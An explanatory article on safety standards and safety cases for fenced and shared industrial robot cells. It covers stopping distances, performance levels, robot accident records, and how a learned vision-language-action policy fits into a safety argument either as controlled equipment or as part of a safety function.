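# Safety cases for fenced and shared robot cells under learned control

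## Robot cells, safety functions and safety cases

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves tools or workpieces in a factory, warehouse or laboratory. By 2023, companies worldwide had put more than 4.2 million of them to work, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). An ordinary arm follows its program even if someone is standing in the way, and one strong enough to swing a car door can break a person's skull. For decades, factories have therefore put robots behind fences and wired the gates so that opening one stops the machine. That arrangement is now under strain because manufacturers want people and robots to share floor space, and because software trained on data has begun to choose motions that technicians used to program.

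The main international standard for robot cell safety is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its requirements are easier to follow with an example, such as an arm that picks steel brackets out of a bin and sets them one at a time in a fixture, a clamp that holds each bracket still for the next operation. The brackets weigh two kilograms each, have sharp edges and lie jumbled in the bin.

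In the second part of the standard, ISO (2025) defines a series of terms, each including the one before. For a machine like this one, the robot is the arm and its controller. The robot system adds the gripper and the camera that looks into the bin, and the robot application adds the brackets, the fixture and the task program. A robot cell is the application together with the safeguards that protect people from it.

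A robot cell does not need walls. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) lists light curtains, laser scanners and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives to a fence. Roberta Nelson Shea chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms. The safeguarded space is the space that the protective measures enclose, whether with steel mesh or sensors. ISO 10218 assumes a workplace closed to the public and an operator who is a working adult, and it does not cover hospitals, homes or shops. The 2025 edition does not use the phrase "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool and workpiece, can be fit for people to work beside. For example, a padded arm can still injure someone if it is holding a sharp bracket.

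### Maker, integrator, user

Three parties share the work of making the bracket cell safe. The robot maker builds the arm and sells it to many customers without knowing how they will use it. The integrator turns the arm into a cell by choosing the gripper, placing the bin and the fixture, assessing the risks, installing the safeguards and checking that they work. The user is the company that runs the cell day to day, and its employees are the operators.

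ISO 10218 has two parts because the hazards vary so much with the use. Part 1 covers the arm alone, which ISO (2025) treats as "partly completed machinery", and Part 2 covers its integration. In its introduction, ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. The same arm could carry either, and only the integrator knows which. The maker provides capabilities, such as stopping on command or holding the arm below a speed limit, and the data an integrator needs to use them. Nelson Shea counts more than twenty safety functions that Part 1 now requires, up from a few in the 2011 edition.

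Part 2 applies to whoever integrates the cell. Nelson Shea notes that many factories buy an arm, a gripper and fencing, assemble the cell themselves, and may not realise that Part 2 applies to them. When someone else integrates the cell, the user should receive an instruction handbook that explains the whole cell, its intended use and the limits of its motion.

By ANSI's count, Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223 in the 2025 revision. According to Nelson Shea, much of the added text spells out what careful readers had already inferred from the older version. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2025) published the US national adoption of both ISO parts, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in September 2025, replacing the 2012 edition. The US standard then gained a third part, on the duties of users, which the ISO series lacks. Following an ISO standard is voluntary in itself, but contracts and laws,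 such as the EU's rules on machinery, can give it force.

### Design it out, guard it, warn about it

Both parts of ISO 10218 refer readers elsewhere for the risk assessment method. The 2011 edition of Part 1 listed six matters to consider. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares that edition with the new one line by line and finds that the new one replaces the list with a single sentence requiring the robot maker to follow ISO 12100, the general standard on risk for all machinery.

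ISO 12100 is under revision. Voters rejected the second draft at the end of 2025, and a third went out for comment in the summer of 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*. The revision matters less for robot cells than it might because ISO 10218 cites the 2010 edition by date. The drafts also leave the core procedure, the risk reduction flowchart, unchanged, according to IBF Solutions.

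The procedure starts with the limits of the machine, which include what it is for, who will be near it, how far it reaches, and how long its parts last. The designer then lists the hazards and estimates the risk of each one, which combines the severity of a possible injury with its probability. In the second draft (ISO, 2025), that probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and their chances of getting out of the way. For the bracket cell, the hazards would include the arm crushing someone against the fixture, a bracket flying out of a failing gripper, and cuts from the edges of the steel.

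If a risk is too high, the designer must reduce it, and the order of the measures is fixed.

1. Design the hazard out. The integrator could feed the bin by a chute from outside the cell, so that nobody walks in to refill it. Moving the fixture away from a pillar removes a place where the arm could pin a person. A lighter or slower arm hits less hard.
2. Safeguard against what is left. This is the place of the fence, the gate switch and the light curtain.
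3. Inform people about what the first two steps could not remove. The handbook might warn that the gripper drops its bracket when the air supply fails, and tell the maintenance crew to wear cut-resistant gloves.

The order reflects how dependable each measure is. A chute keeps people out of the cell for as long as it stands there, whereas experience shows, in the words of the draft, that "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated". Instructions are weaker still because people might not follow them, so a designer must not rely on training where a fence or a design change is practicable. The risk estimate must also account for the temptation to bypass safeguards. If freeing a jammed bracket means opening the gate, halting production and walking round to a reset button, sooner or later someone will tape over the switch.

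### Safety functions and performance levels

Many safeguards, such as gates, work only if their control equipment works, whereas a welded panel needs no electronics. ISO 12100 defines a safety function as any function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping the arm when the gate opens is a safety function, but counting finished brackets is not, because a wrong count doesn't increase the risk of injury.

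A safety function needs a precise description before anyone builds it. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, lists what the description must contain. For the bracket cell, a short description might specify that opening the gate triggers a protective stop, which is an automatic stop that a safeguard sets off to protect a person. (A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button.) The arm must reach its safe state, standstill, within half a second. The function is active whenever the robot runs automatically. The arm may restart only after someone has closed the gate and pressed a reset button outside the fence. The description must also specify what happens when the power fails and how reliable the whole chain must be.

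ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related parts of machine controls, grades that reliability by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each grade corresponds to a range of PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when somebody needed it. A gate switch that stops the arm for no reason has also failed, but safely. The 2023 edition shortens the abbreviation to PFH and uses an average frequency instead of a probability, which DGUV describes as a change without technical consequences. The bands below are from the 2006 edition, as reproduced in *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the safety sensor maker Keyence. The last column converts them into years of continuous running.

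| PL | PFHd, per hour | Average time to one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Engineers cannot observe a gate switch for a thousand years, so they calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the components, the amount of redundancy, and the share of faults that the equipment detects in itself. The parts of a safety function work in series, and the preferred method is to add their rates. Suppose the gate switch contributes 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller that reads it 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the circuit that cuts power to the motors 2 × 10⁻⁷. The sum is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the band for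 PL d.

PL d is also the usual requirement for robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required it for every arm, while the 2025 edition requires it for Class II robots and allows PL b for Class I. A Class I arm may weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Few factories would accept bin picking at that speed, so the bracket arm would almost certainly be Class II.

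A PFHd measures how often a safeguard fails dangerously, and the injury rate can be much lower or much higher. The gate function, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in a cell that runs 6,000 hours a year, will fail dangerously about once in 670 years. That failure injures someone only if a person opens the gate before anybody finds the fault, the arm is moving close by, and the person is too slow to dodge. Injuries from this cause should therefore be rarer than the failures.

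But the figure leaves out every injury that happens while the function is working as specified. For example, a worker may climb over the fence, an integrator may put the gate so close to the bin that a worker's hand gets there before the arm stops, or a colleague may close the gate and press reset while someone is still inside. No component has failed in any of these cases, and a PL e gate function would not have prevented them any better than a PL a one. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a documented plan for avoiding specification mistakes, but the plan does not produce a number.

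### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce one for their regulators. A safety case contains a claim to be established, evidence from measurements, calculations or inspections, and an argument that explains how the evidence supports the claim.

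For the bracket cell, one claim might be that nobody who walks in through the gate can touch a moving arm. The argument is that opening the gate stops the arm before a person can walk from the gate to the nearest point the arm can reach. The evidence would then include the PFHd calculation for the gate function, the stopping time measured with the heaviest bracket in the gripper, and the tape-measured distance from the gate to that point. This layout shows what each piece of evidence supports, so if someone later fits a heavier gripper, it is clear that the stopping time needs measuring again. A clean accident record would add little; the draft of ISO 12100 warns designers against presuming that risk is low because there have been no accidents.

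ISO 10218 does not require a document called a safety case. Part 2 has clauses on risk assessment, verification and validation, and information for use, plus an annex of about 35 pages on ways to check the design and its protective measures. An integrator who follows it ends up with a risk assessment, test records and a handbook. ISO 12100 adds that the documentation must record details including the assumptions, hazards, protective measures and remaining risks, but it does not require the risk assessment to be delivered with the machine. These documents generally lack an argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion that the cell is safe. The committee worked out that argument when it wrote the requirements, and an integrator who complies with them relies on it.

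Any safety case for an ISO 10218 cell therefore has to reconstruct the reasoning for why meeting the standard's requirements should make the cell safe. This has little practical use for an ordinary fenced cell, where compliance is enough. It becomes useful when a cell differs from what the committee had in mind, because someone then has to work out which steps of the reasoning depended on the original conditions.

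### Programmed and learned motion

A conventional arm's program is a list of recorded positions. A technician uses a handheld control to move the arm to each position in turn, such as a point above the bin and then the fixture, and records it. The controller replays the sequence, so every cycle is nearly the same. Jumbled brackets each need a different grip, so a camera usually locates the bracket and a program shifts the grasping point to match. The paths now vary, but an engineer wrote the rule that produces them and can tell what its limits are.

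A learned policy is a controller that acquires its mapping from sensor data to motion through training. In a common version, people steer the arm through many picks while a computer records the camera images and movements. Training then adjusts a neural network's parameters until its output resembles the recorded movements. The trained network contains no code about brackets and no list of points for the arm to follow.

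The type that has drawn most attention is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the brackets in the fixture, flat side down", and usually the current angles of the arm's joints. It outputs low-level motor commands, such as joint velocities. Many VLAs issue these commands in chunks, often covering about a second, and take in new images before issuing the next chunk. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, see the appeal of VLAs for factories that make many products in small batches. Switching to a new bracket might require a new instruction or a few demonstrations rather than a programmer.

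Factories have not reached that point yet. Kube and colleagues at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal scored 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction. They used a language model for the scoring and checked it against expert judgement. Because they set it to be conservative, it may have counted some abilities as missing when developers had just not written about them.

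Learned policies complicate safety because nobody can list the robot's paths beforehand. One reason is the number of possible inputs. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever record, but no one can say in advance which of the others will turn up when the light changes or a glove falls into the bin. Nor can anyone read the paths off the network's parameters. Some policies also use random numbers, so the same image can lead to different motions.

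A robot's actions also change the scene, which becomes its next input. Kube and colleagues identify this feedback loop as a basic difference from models that handle only text or images. If the gripper nudges a bracket a centimetre to the left, every later image will be different, and every later movement may be too. Small deviations can lead the arm into situations that its training never covered. The second draft of ISO 12100 adds a related problem, the "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence, to its list of reasons why a machine may malfunction.

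An integrator can still specify the arm's reach, maximum joint speeds and payload in advance. The arm's reach and top speed are properties of the hardware, and they stay the same whichever software picks the motion. ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), a technical report on machine learning in machinery, also deals with limits, covering applications "designed to act within specific limits".

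## The safety argument for a fenced cell, and how people get hurt inside one

When fenced, the bracket cell has a short safety case. Four premises support its claim that the moving robot injures nobody while the cell runs in automatic mode.

1. Nobody is within the arm's reach while it moves.
2. When someone opens the gate or breaks a light curtain, the arm stops before that person can get to it.
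3. The arm, the brackets and anything the process gives off, such as sparks or a laser beam, stay inside.
4. Nobody is inside when the arm starts again.

A fenced cell protects people by being empty whenever the arm is moving, which the stop and the restart check are there to ensure. Containment protects people who never go in, such as a forklift driver passing the fence. The argument also depends on a stopped robot being harmless. This is nearly true of an arm bolted to the floor, although its gripper may still drop a bracket. It is false of a balancing humanoid, which would fall over if a light curtain cut its power.

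Nothing on the list concerns how the arm's motions are generated. If a random number generator replaced the bin-picking software and sent the arm to a new position every second, the arm would wreck the fixture and ruin a lot of brackets, but it would not hurt anyone as long as the four premises held. So an integrator who puts a learned policy behind a fence does not have to show that its training data were good, that it copes with a glove in the bin, or that it never swings the arm towards the gate. The policy is part of the equipment that the safety functions control, and no safety function relies on it.

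The wiring must also keep the safety functions independent of the policy. The gate switch must stop the arm whatever the policy commands, and the computer running the policy must have no way to change the safety controller's settings. If the policy could raise the speed limit or reset a protective stop, the integrator would have to show that the policy never did so wrongly.

### Placing a light curtain

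An integrator might replace one fence panel with a light curtain so that a worker can push fresh bins in. The curtain is a row of parallel infrared beams, and blocking any of them triggers a protective stop. Because the curtain does not physically block people, it has to stand far enough from the arm that the arm stops before a person can reach it.

ISO 13855 covers that distance. The edition in force is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the one from 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

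S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the smallest permissible distance between the curtain and the hazard zone. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. T is the time from when something blocks a beam until the arm is no longer dangerous, calculated as the sum of the safety controls' response time, the arm's stopping time, and a tolerance. An integrator who measures T on the machine takes the highest of ten measurements. DDS is the distance a hand can get through or past the curtain before the curtain responds. Z is a margin for errors and changes such as measurement error and fading brakes.

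In the bracket cell example, the controls respond in 0.08 seconds, the arm stops in 0.37 seconds, and the tolerance is 0.05 seconds, so T is 0.5 seconds. The curtain detects anything at least 30 millimetres thick. The example uses the 2010 edition's rule for fine curtains, under which DDS is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. The 2024 edition has more supplements to check, including for reaching over or under the beams, and uses the largest. Z is 50 millimetres.

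At the faster speed, the distance is 2,000 × 0.5 + 128 + 50 = 1,178 millimetres. Because this is above 500, the designer may recalculate at walking speed, provided the new result is not below 500. That gives 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 + 50 = 978 millimetres, so the curtain must stand at least that far from the hazard zone. Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 millimetres, so a heavier gripper or worn brakes can leave a curtain that was correctly placed too close.

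The integrator also has to decide where the hazard zone begins. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, wrote for its inspectors, distinguishes the space an arm could physically reach, the restricted space left after the integrator has limited its travel, and the operating space the task uses. Mechanical stops or a safety function that monitors the arm's position can set the limits of the restricted space. When the arm follows recorded positions, the integrator knows the operating space and may be tempted to measure from its edge. A learned policy has no list of positions, so the integrator has to measure from the edge of the restricted space.

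That edge has to allow for the distance an arm travels before it stops. According to Pilz, the 2024 edition makes designers account for how far the danger point shifts after the curtain trips. An arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.16 metres while the controls respond, then another 0.37 metres if it brakes evenly. If the position limit trips only at the edge, the arm can end up half a metre beyond it, so the hazard zone has to include that half metre.

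The formula also assumes that the person is at least 14 and isn't running, jumping or falling, since ISO excludes those cases from the standard. Someone who stumbles through the curtain at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the half second the arm takes to stop, and could hit it while it is still moving. A gate that stays locked until the arm has stopped prevents this, though a worker who has to wait at it every time may come to resent it.

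A curtain or gate also needs a safe way to restart. Once a worker has walked through the curtain, the beams are clear again, and a colleague at the control panel may think the cell is empty. ISO uses the term whole body access for a cell that a person can be completely inside, and requires extra measures there against an unexpected reset or restart. One measure is to put the reset button where nobody can press it from inside, and the 2024 edition has rules for calculating how far a person inside can reach over, through, under or around the safeguard. Somebody outside can still press the button without looking. The alternative is to use sensors that detect people in the cell.

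### What may change when the policy changes

The numbers above depend on the arm's speed, load and reach, so a learned policy in a fenced cell must still stay within limits on all three, although none of these limits concern its judgement.

The arm's speed affects both its stopping time and how strong the fence must be. An arm with an effective moving mass of 100 kilograms delivers 200 joules if it hits a panel at 2 metres per second and 800 joules at 4 metres per second, so panels chosen for the lower speed may give way at the higher one. With a recorded program, the integrator can measure stopping times along the path the arm will take. A learned policy may swing the arm at full stretch in a direction nobody tested, so the measurements have to cover the worst combination of pose, speed and load that the limits allow. The robot's speed-limiting safety function should enforce the speed limit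 used in those measurements, because a policy that moved slowly during testing may move faster later.

Load is easier to overlook. The integrator measured the stopping time with one two-kilogram bracket in the gripper, but jumbled brackets hook into one another, and the policy may lift four at once. If the gripper can hold eight kilograms, the integrator should measure the stopping time with that load, or the controller needs a way to detect an overload and prevent the lift.

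The distance from ISO 13855 gives no protection against thrown parts, because the standard excludes ejected materials. OSHA's chapter lists parts release and gripper failure among the sources of projectiles. With a conventional program, something usually has to break or slip for a part to fly, but a learned policy can command the gripper to open in the middle of a swing. A bracket released 1.5 metres above the floor, at 5 metres per second and an upward angle of 45 degrees, rises to about 2.1 metres and clears a two-metre fence a little over a metre away. At 2 metres per second, it could not rise above about 1.7 metres even if the arm threw it straight up. The integrator can lower the speed limit, raise the fence, put a roof on the cell, or install a safety function that keeps the gripper shut except over the bin and the fixture. If the tool is a laser, the walls have to withstand the beam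 wherever the policy might point it.

Once these limits are in place, retraining does not reopen the safety case, even if an engineer loads a new version every night. New network parameters change which way the arm goes and how often it succeeds, but not how long it takes to stop from the permitted speed with the permitted load, or where the reset button is. OSHA suggests that employers compare the checksum of the safety settings, a short code computed from them, with the one from the last inspection. Its chapter is not about learned policies, but the check suits them well. A change to any setting will almost certainly change the checksum, so a matching checksum before and after an update indicates that the speed and position limits are unchanged. A new gripper or a heavier bracket does reopen the safety case.

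Retraining can still affect safety indirectly. If a policy drops more brackets, people enter the cell more often, and most of the deaths in the injury records are of people who had gone to a machine that could still move.

### Deaths and injuries

The first American known to have died in a robot accident worked at a Ford plant in Michigan. On 25 January 1979, a day when the plant's automated inventory system was malfunctioning, an arm that fetched parts struck and killed the worker. The arm kept running, and half an hour passed before anyone found the body (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*).

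That last detail comes from *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), the most thorough count of such deaths. Layne works at NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety. He searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to check that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of those 41, 34 involved stationary robots, and in 32 a robot moving under its own power hit the person.

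Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are small jobs, and the person doing them usually wants the machine running again in a minute or two.

The true share of deaths that occurred during maintenance is probably higher, because older descriptions are brief. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 cases up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Layne treats his counts of such details as lower bounds and thinks the keyword search missed some deaths. The study cannot give a death rate because it has no figures for how many people worked near robots. Only about a quarter of the descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, so it is unclear how many victims had passed a working safeguard.

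Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) analysed severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. They found 77 robot accidents, 54 of them involving stationary robots, and grouped the accounts by task, trigger and contributing factors. They concluded that cells need guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, and that measures to limit harm after contact should concentrate on finger amputations. A sensor that detects only a whole person, or a fence with an opening for parts, may not protect a hand. They also called for more structured and detailed reports, so the existing accounts probably give only a rough idea of what people were doing.

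Korean records are better on that point. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% of them, installation or preparation for 11%, and robot operation for 46%. The accidents during operation typically happened outside normal production, when people were pulling out a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products were in order, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Just over half of the victims were caught or crushed, and 12 were hit by flying objects.

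Lee and colleagues list unsafe behaviour, including "access to dangerous places or parts", as the direct cause of 237 accidents, and recommend that risk assessments pay more attention to operators' personal traits. This is somewhat unfair to the workers. Someone who reaches a moving robot has behaved unsafely, but a cell that lets them do it also has a design fault, which under ISO 12100 should be dealt with before anyone's habits.

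The newest large dataset, in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers milder injuries. Three reviewers checked 2,399 candidate claims and kept 1,076, about 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. The robot was powered in 522 claims and unpowered in 202, and the rest were unclear. The claims with an unpowered robot presumably include many strains, cuts and falls, which a fence is not meant to prevent. The robot was caged in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, and the reviewers could not tell in the other 590.

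The researchers report that three quarters of the claims involved robotic arms in collaborative applications, but this is weak evidence about modern shared cells. They counted assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding as collaborative applications, and their data start in 2001, when ordinary industrial arms did most of that work. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. The researchers suggest that better standards may have helped, which is plausible but hard to know without a count of robots or working hours.

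All these sources leave out the hours in which nothing happened because the gate was shut and the cell was empty, so they cannot show how much safer a fence makes a cell. They do show that people regularly get within reach of robots that can still move, and individual cases show how this happens.

Regina Elsea was 20 and operated machines at Ajin, a car parts factory in Alabama. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, she entered a cell on 18 June 2016 to deal with a sensor fault. A machine started up and a robotic arm struck and killed her. None of the several people in the cell had cut off and locked its power, a procedure known as lockout. Ajin had a written lockout procedure, but in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers had entered cells without following it at least five times in front of their supervisors,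 who did nothing. The company pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. A safety case for that cell could have cited the lockout procedure as evidence that nobody would be inside at restart, but that claim would have been wrong for at least two years.

Other people were killed or injured even though a gate interlock was in place. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment*, a summary of an official investigation, describes a June 2020 death in a machine that stacks goods on pallets, not a robot arm. The worker was trying to clear a jam or adjust a part and squeezed through a gap between the frame and the safety gate. Because the gate stayed closed, the machine kept running. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a February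 2019 injury to a worker who went into a machine to look into a problem with a laser and closed the interlocked door behind him. With the door shut, the interlock no longer prevented motion.

A death in September 2026 shows how weak a visual check can be. 설 (2026) reported it for the Korean news site iNews24 in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*. Staff at a food factory in Goseong were testing robotic pallet-loading equipment when a fault occurred. They stopped the equipment, dealt with the fault and told the workers to leave. Nobody noticed that a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, straightening goods on a pallet, and the restarted equipment crushed his upper body. He died four days later. Police were still investigating when the article appeared.

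### Entries that a learned policy adds

Demonstrations, resets and failed grasps give people new reasons to enter the bracket cell. The injury studies do not report cells with learned policies separately, so any estimate of how much these entries matter has to rest on arithmetic and on what existing safeguards can do.

Failed grasps continue for as long as the cell runs. A cell that makes 600 picks an hour for 6,000 hours a year makes 3.6 million picks. If one pick in a thousand ends with a bracket that only a person can free, someone enters the cell 3,600 times a year. At one in a hundred, someone enters 36,000 times, or about once every ten minutes of operation.

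The gate function can handle an entry every ten minutes. It still fails dangerously only about once in 670 years, although at that rate of entry a fault is unlikely to be found before someone next relies on the gate. Human error is the greater risk. Suppose that in one entry out of 100,000, a colleague shuts the gate and presses reset while somebody is still inside. That would happen about once in 28 years at 3,600 entries a year, and about once in three years at 36,000. The 1-in-100,000 rate is invented, but whatever the true rate, the number of dangerous restarts grows in proportion to the number of entries. The integrator of a fenced cell therefore needs to account for how often the policy fails, but can ignore how it chooses its motions.

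An arm that stops after a failed grasp can also start moving again when a worker steps in to clear the fault. OSHA describes a technician who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot stood still in automatic mode. The program had been waiting for that sensor, and once the reflector was clean, the robot resumed its path and hit him. A learned policy may likewise produce no motion because nothing in the camera image leads to any. When a worker lifts out the stuck bracket, the image changes, and the next command can follow within a second. A stationary arm is not in a safe state unless a protective stop is holding it there.

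For tasks that need a person inside the cell while the robot moves, integrators have long used manual mode. OSHA's chapter describes the conditions. The arm moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and the person inside holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on the handheld control. The arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops it, because a frightened person may do either. The layout must leave the person room to get out of the way.

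Manual reduced-speed mode was designed for a technician who chooses each movement, so it only partly suits demonstrations. A policy trained on recorded movements tends to copy their speed, so demonstrations at 250 millimetres per second give a slow policy unless engineers speed up the data afterwards. Someone guiding the arm with both hands also needs an enabling switch in the handle or a pedal. OSHA lists hand guiding in automatic mode as a collaborative technique, in which the robot moves only while the worker holds down a control. A cell that uses it for demonstrations has people and a moving robot in the same space, so the safety argument based on the fence no longer covers that work.

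It is safer to steer the arm from outside the closed fence, with a joystick or a second, smaller arm whose movements the robot copies. The arm can then run at production speed, since nobody is within reach. But after each demonstration somebody has to empty the fixture and jumble the brackets again, so 500 demonstrations may mean 500 entries, usually by people in a hurry to record the next one. These entries are safe if opening the gate stops the arm and whoever goes in keeps control of the restart, for example by carrying a key the cell needs to start.

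Manual mode fits worst when the policy is moving the arm and an engineer stands inside the fence to watch or correct it. Under OSHA's chapter, the person teaching the robot must have control of it. Here the engineer can stop the arm but does not know what it will do next. If the engineer takes 0.7 seconds to notice a wrong movement and let go of the switch, and the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to stop, the arm travels 22 centimetres at the permitted speed, which is enough to trap a hand resting on the fixture.

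Watching a robot run for a few cycles before entering its cell gives little protection. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old worker in 2018 adjusted a sensor and had the operator restart three robots to check the repair. Two full cycles went well. During the third, the worker stepped into the area of one robot, which came down and pushed the worker's head onto a jig. The summary gives no reason for the worker's entry. Two good cycles are decent evidence of what the third will look like when a robot follows recorded positions, but a learned policy may change the cycle because a bracket is lying differently or because the person has stepped into the camera's view.

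Lockout is the strongest protection where the robot does not need to move. Each person who goes in switches off the power and hangs a personal padlock on the switch, so the machine cannot start until everyone has come out and removed theirs. It would have protected the man in Goseong even if nobody had seen him. Lockout works well for replacing a gripper but poorly for frequent jobs such as freeing a bracket. If the procedure takes five minutes and the policy needs help every ten, the cell is stopped half the time, and supervisors will be under the same pressure as those at Ajin. US rules allow other measures for minor, routine servicing during production if they protect people effectively, and a locked gate with a personal key can qualify.

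It is better to make the entries unnecessary, which is also the first step of the ISO 12100 procedure. The policy can try again or drop a badly gripped bracket down a reject chute. A tilting bin can jumble the brackets between demonstrations without anyone going in. When the policy gets stuck, an operator can take over by remote control with the gate shut, and the recording can serve as another demonstration. Someone still has to stop the arm, take the key and go in to free a bracket wedged under the fixture.

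## The learned policy as controlled equipment or as part of a safety function

The bracket policy can move the arm anywhere within the enforced limits because the fence and the gate function protect people whatever it commands. A neural network could also be part of the protection, for example by using a camera to detect people at the entrance to a cell and stopping the arm when one appears. If it missed someone, that person would be next to a moving arm. An integrator therefore needs far more evidence about a network that protects people than about one that only moves brackets, but it isn't always obvious which role a network has.

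ISO/IEC (2024) set out the distinction in TR 5469, a technical report on artificial intelligence and functional safety. The IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, writes standards for electrical equipment and publishes many of them jointly with ISO. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly, so it includes the gate stop but not the fence panels. TR 5469 covers three uses of AI:

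- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that recognises a person and triggers the protective stop.
- Conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, such as a gate switch that stops an arm moved by a VLA.
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a language model that drafts the program for the safety controller.

AI is easiest to deal with as a design tool, because the safety function that ends up in the cell is conventional. An engineer can still read the program, open the gate and time the stop. The danger is a mistake that these checks miss. ISO and the IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications on the same subject, TS 22440. The scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, which the British standards body put out for comment, covers verification as well as design and development. Using AI for verification needs more care, because a model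 that writes both the program and its tests may leave the same thing out of both, such as what happens when the power fails.

The hardest case is AI inside a safety function. ISO/IEC attribute the difficulty to engineers' limited understanding of the relationship the function relies on. A light curtain relies on the simple fact that a solid object blocks a beam. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for what a person looks like in a camera image, so engineers use machine learning, and the resulting model may be neither transparent nor complete. Training can also neglect the cases that matter most. A network trained on thousands of pictures of upright workers may miss a rare case, such as someone lying on the floor beside the fixture.

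### Does the safety case credit the policy?

In functional safety terms, the arm and its tool are the equipment under control. The policy is normally part of the system that runs them for production, and the safety functions reduce the risk from the equipment and that system together. To check whether a policy has taken on a safety role, an assessor can look at whether the safety case credits it with any risk reduction.

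To decide which role the policy plays, the integrator replaces it on paper with a random number generator, subject to the same enforced limits on speed, reach and load. If every claim about people's safety still holds, the policy is controlled equipment. If a claim fails, the policy was reducing a risk, and the behaviour that reduced it needs a precise description, a required performance level and evidence that it reaches that level, like any safety function. The classification depends on the safety argument as well as the software, so the same network can be controlled equipment in one cell and part of a safety function in another.

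**A VLA behind a fence.** Replacing the VLA with a random number generator would hurt nobody here, so the VLA is controlled equipment. The safety case can still rely on the policy without anyone noticing. For example, if the integrator chose a two-metre fence because the policy has never released a bracket in mid-swing, the fence height depends on the policy's good behaviour, when it should depend on an enforced limit. Less obviously, the estimate of restart accidents depends on how often people enter the cell to clear jams, so assuming one jam in a thousand picks relies on the policy to jam rarely. The integrator can avoid this by estimating the risk at a much higher jam rate, counting entries, and stopping production for a review if the count exceeds the assumed figure.

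In a cell with no light curtain or scanner, a camera watches the entrance, a trained network checks each image for people, and the arm stops when the network detects someone. The network is part of the safety function because random output from it would leave people unprotected.

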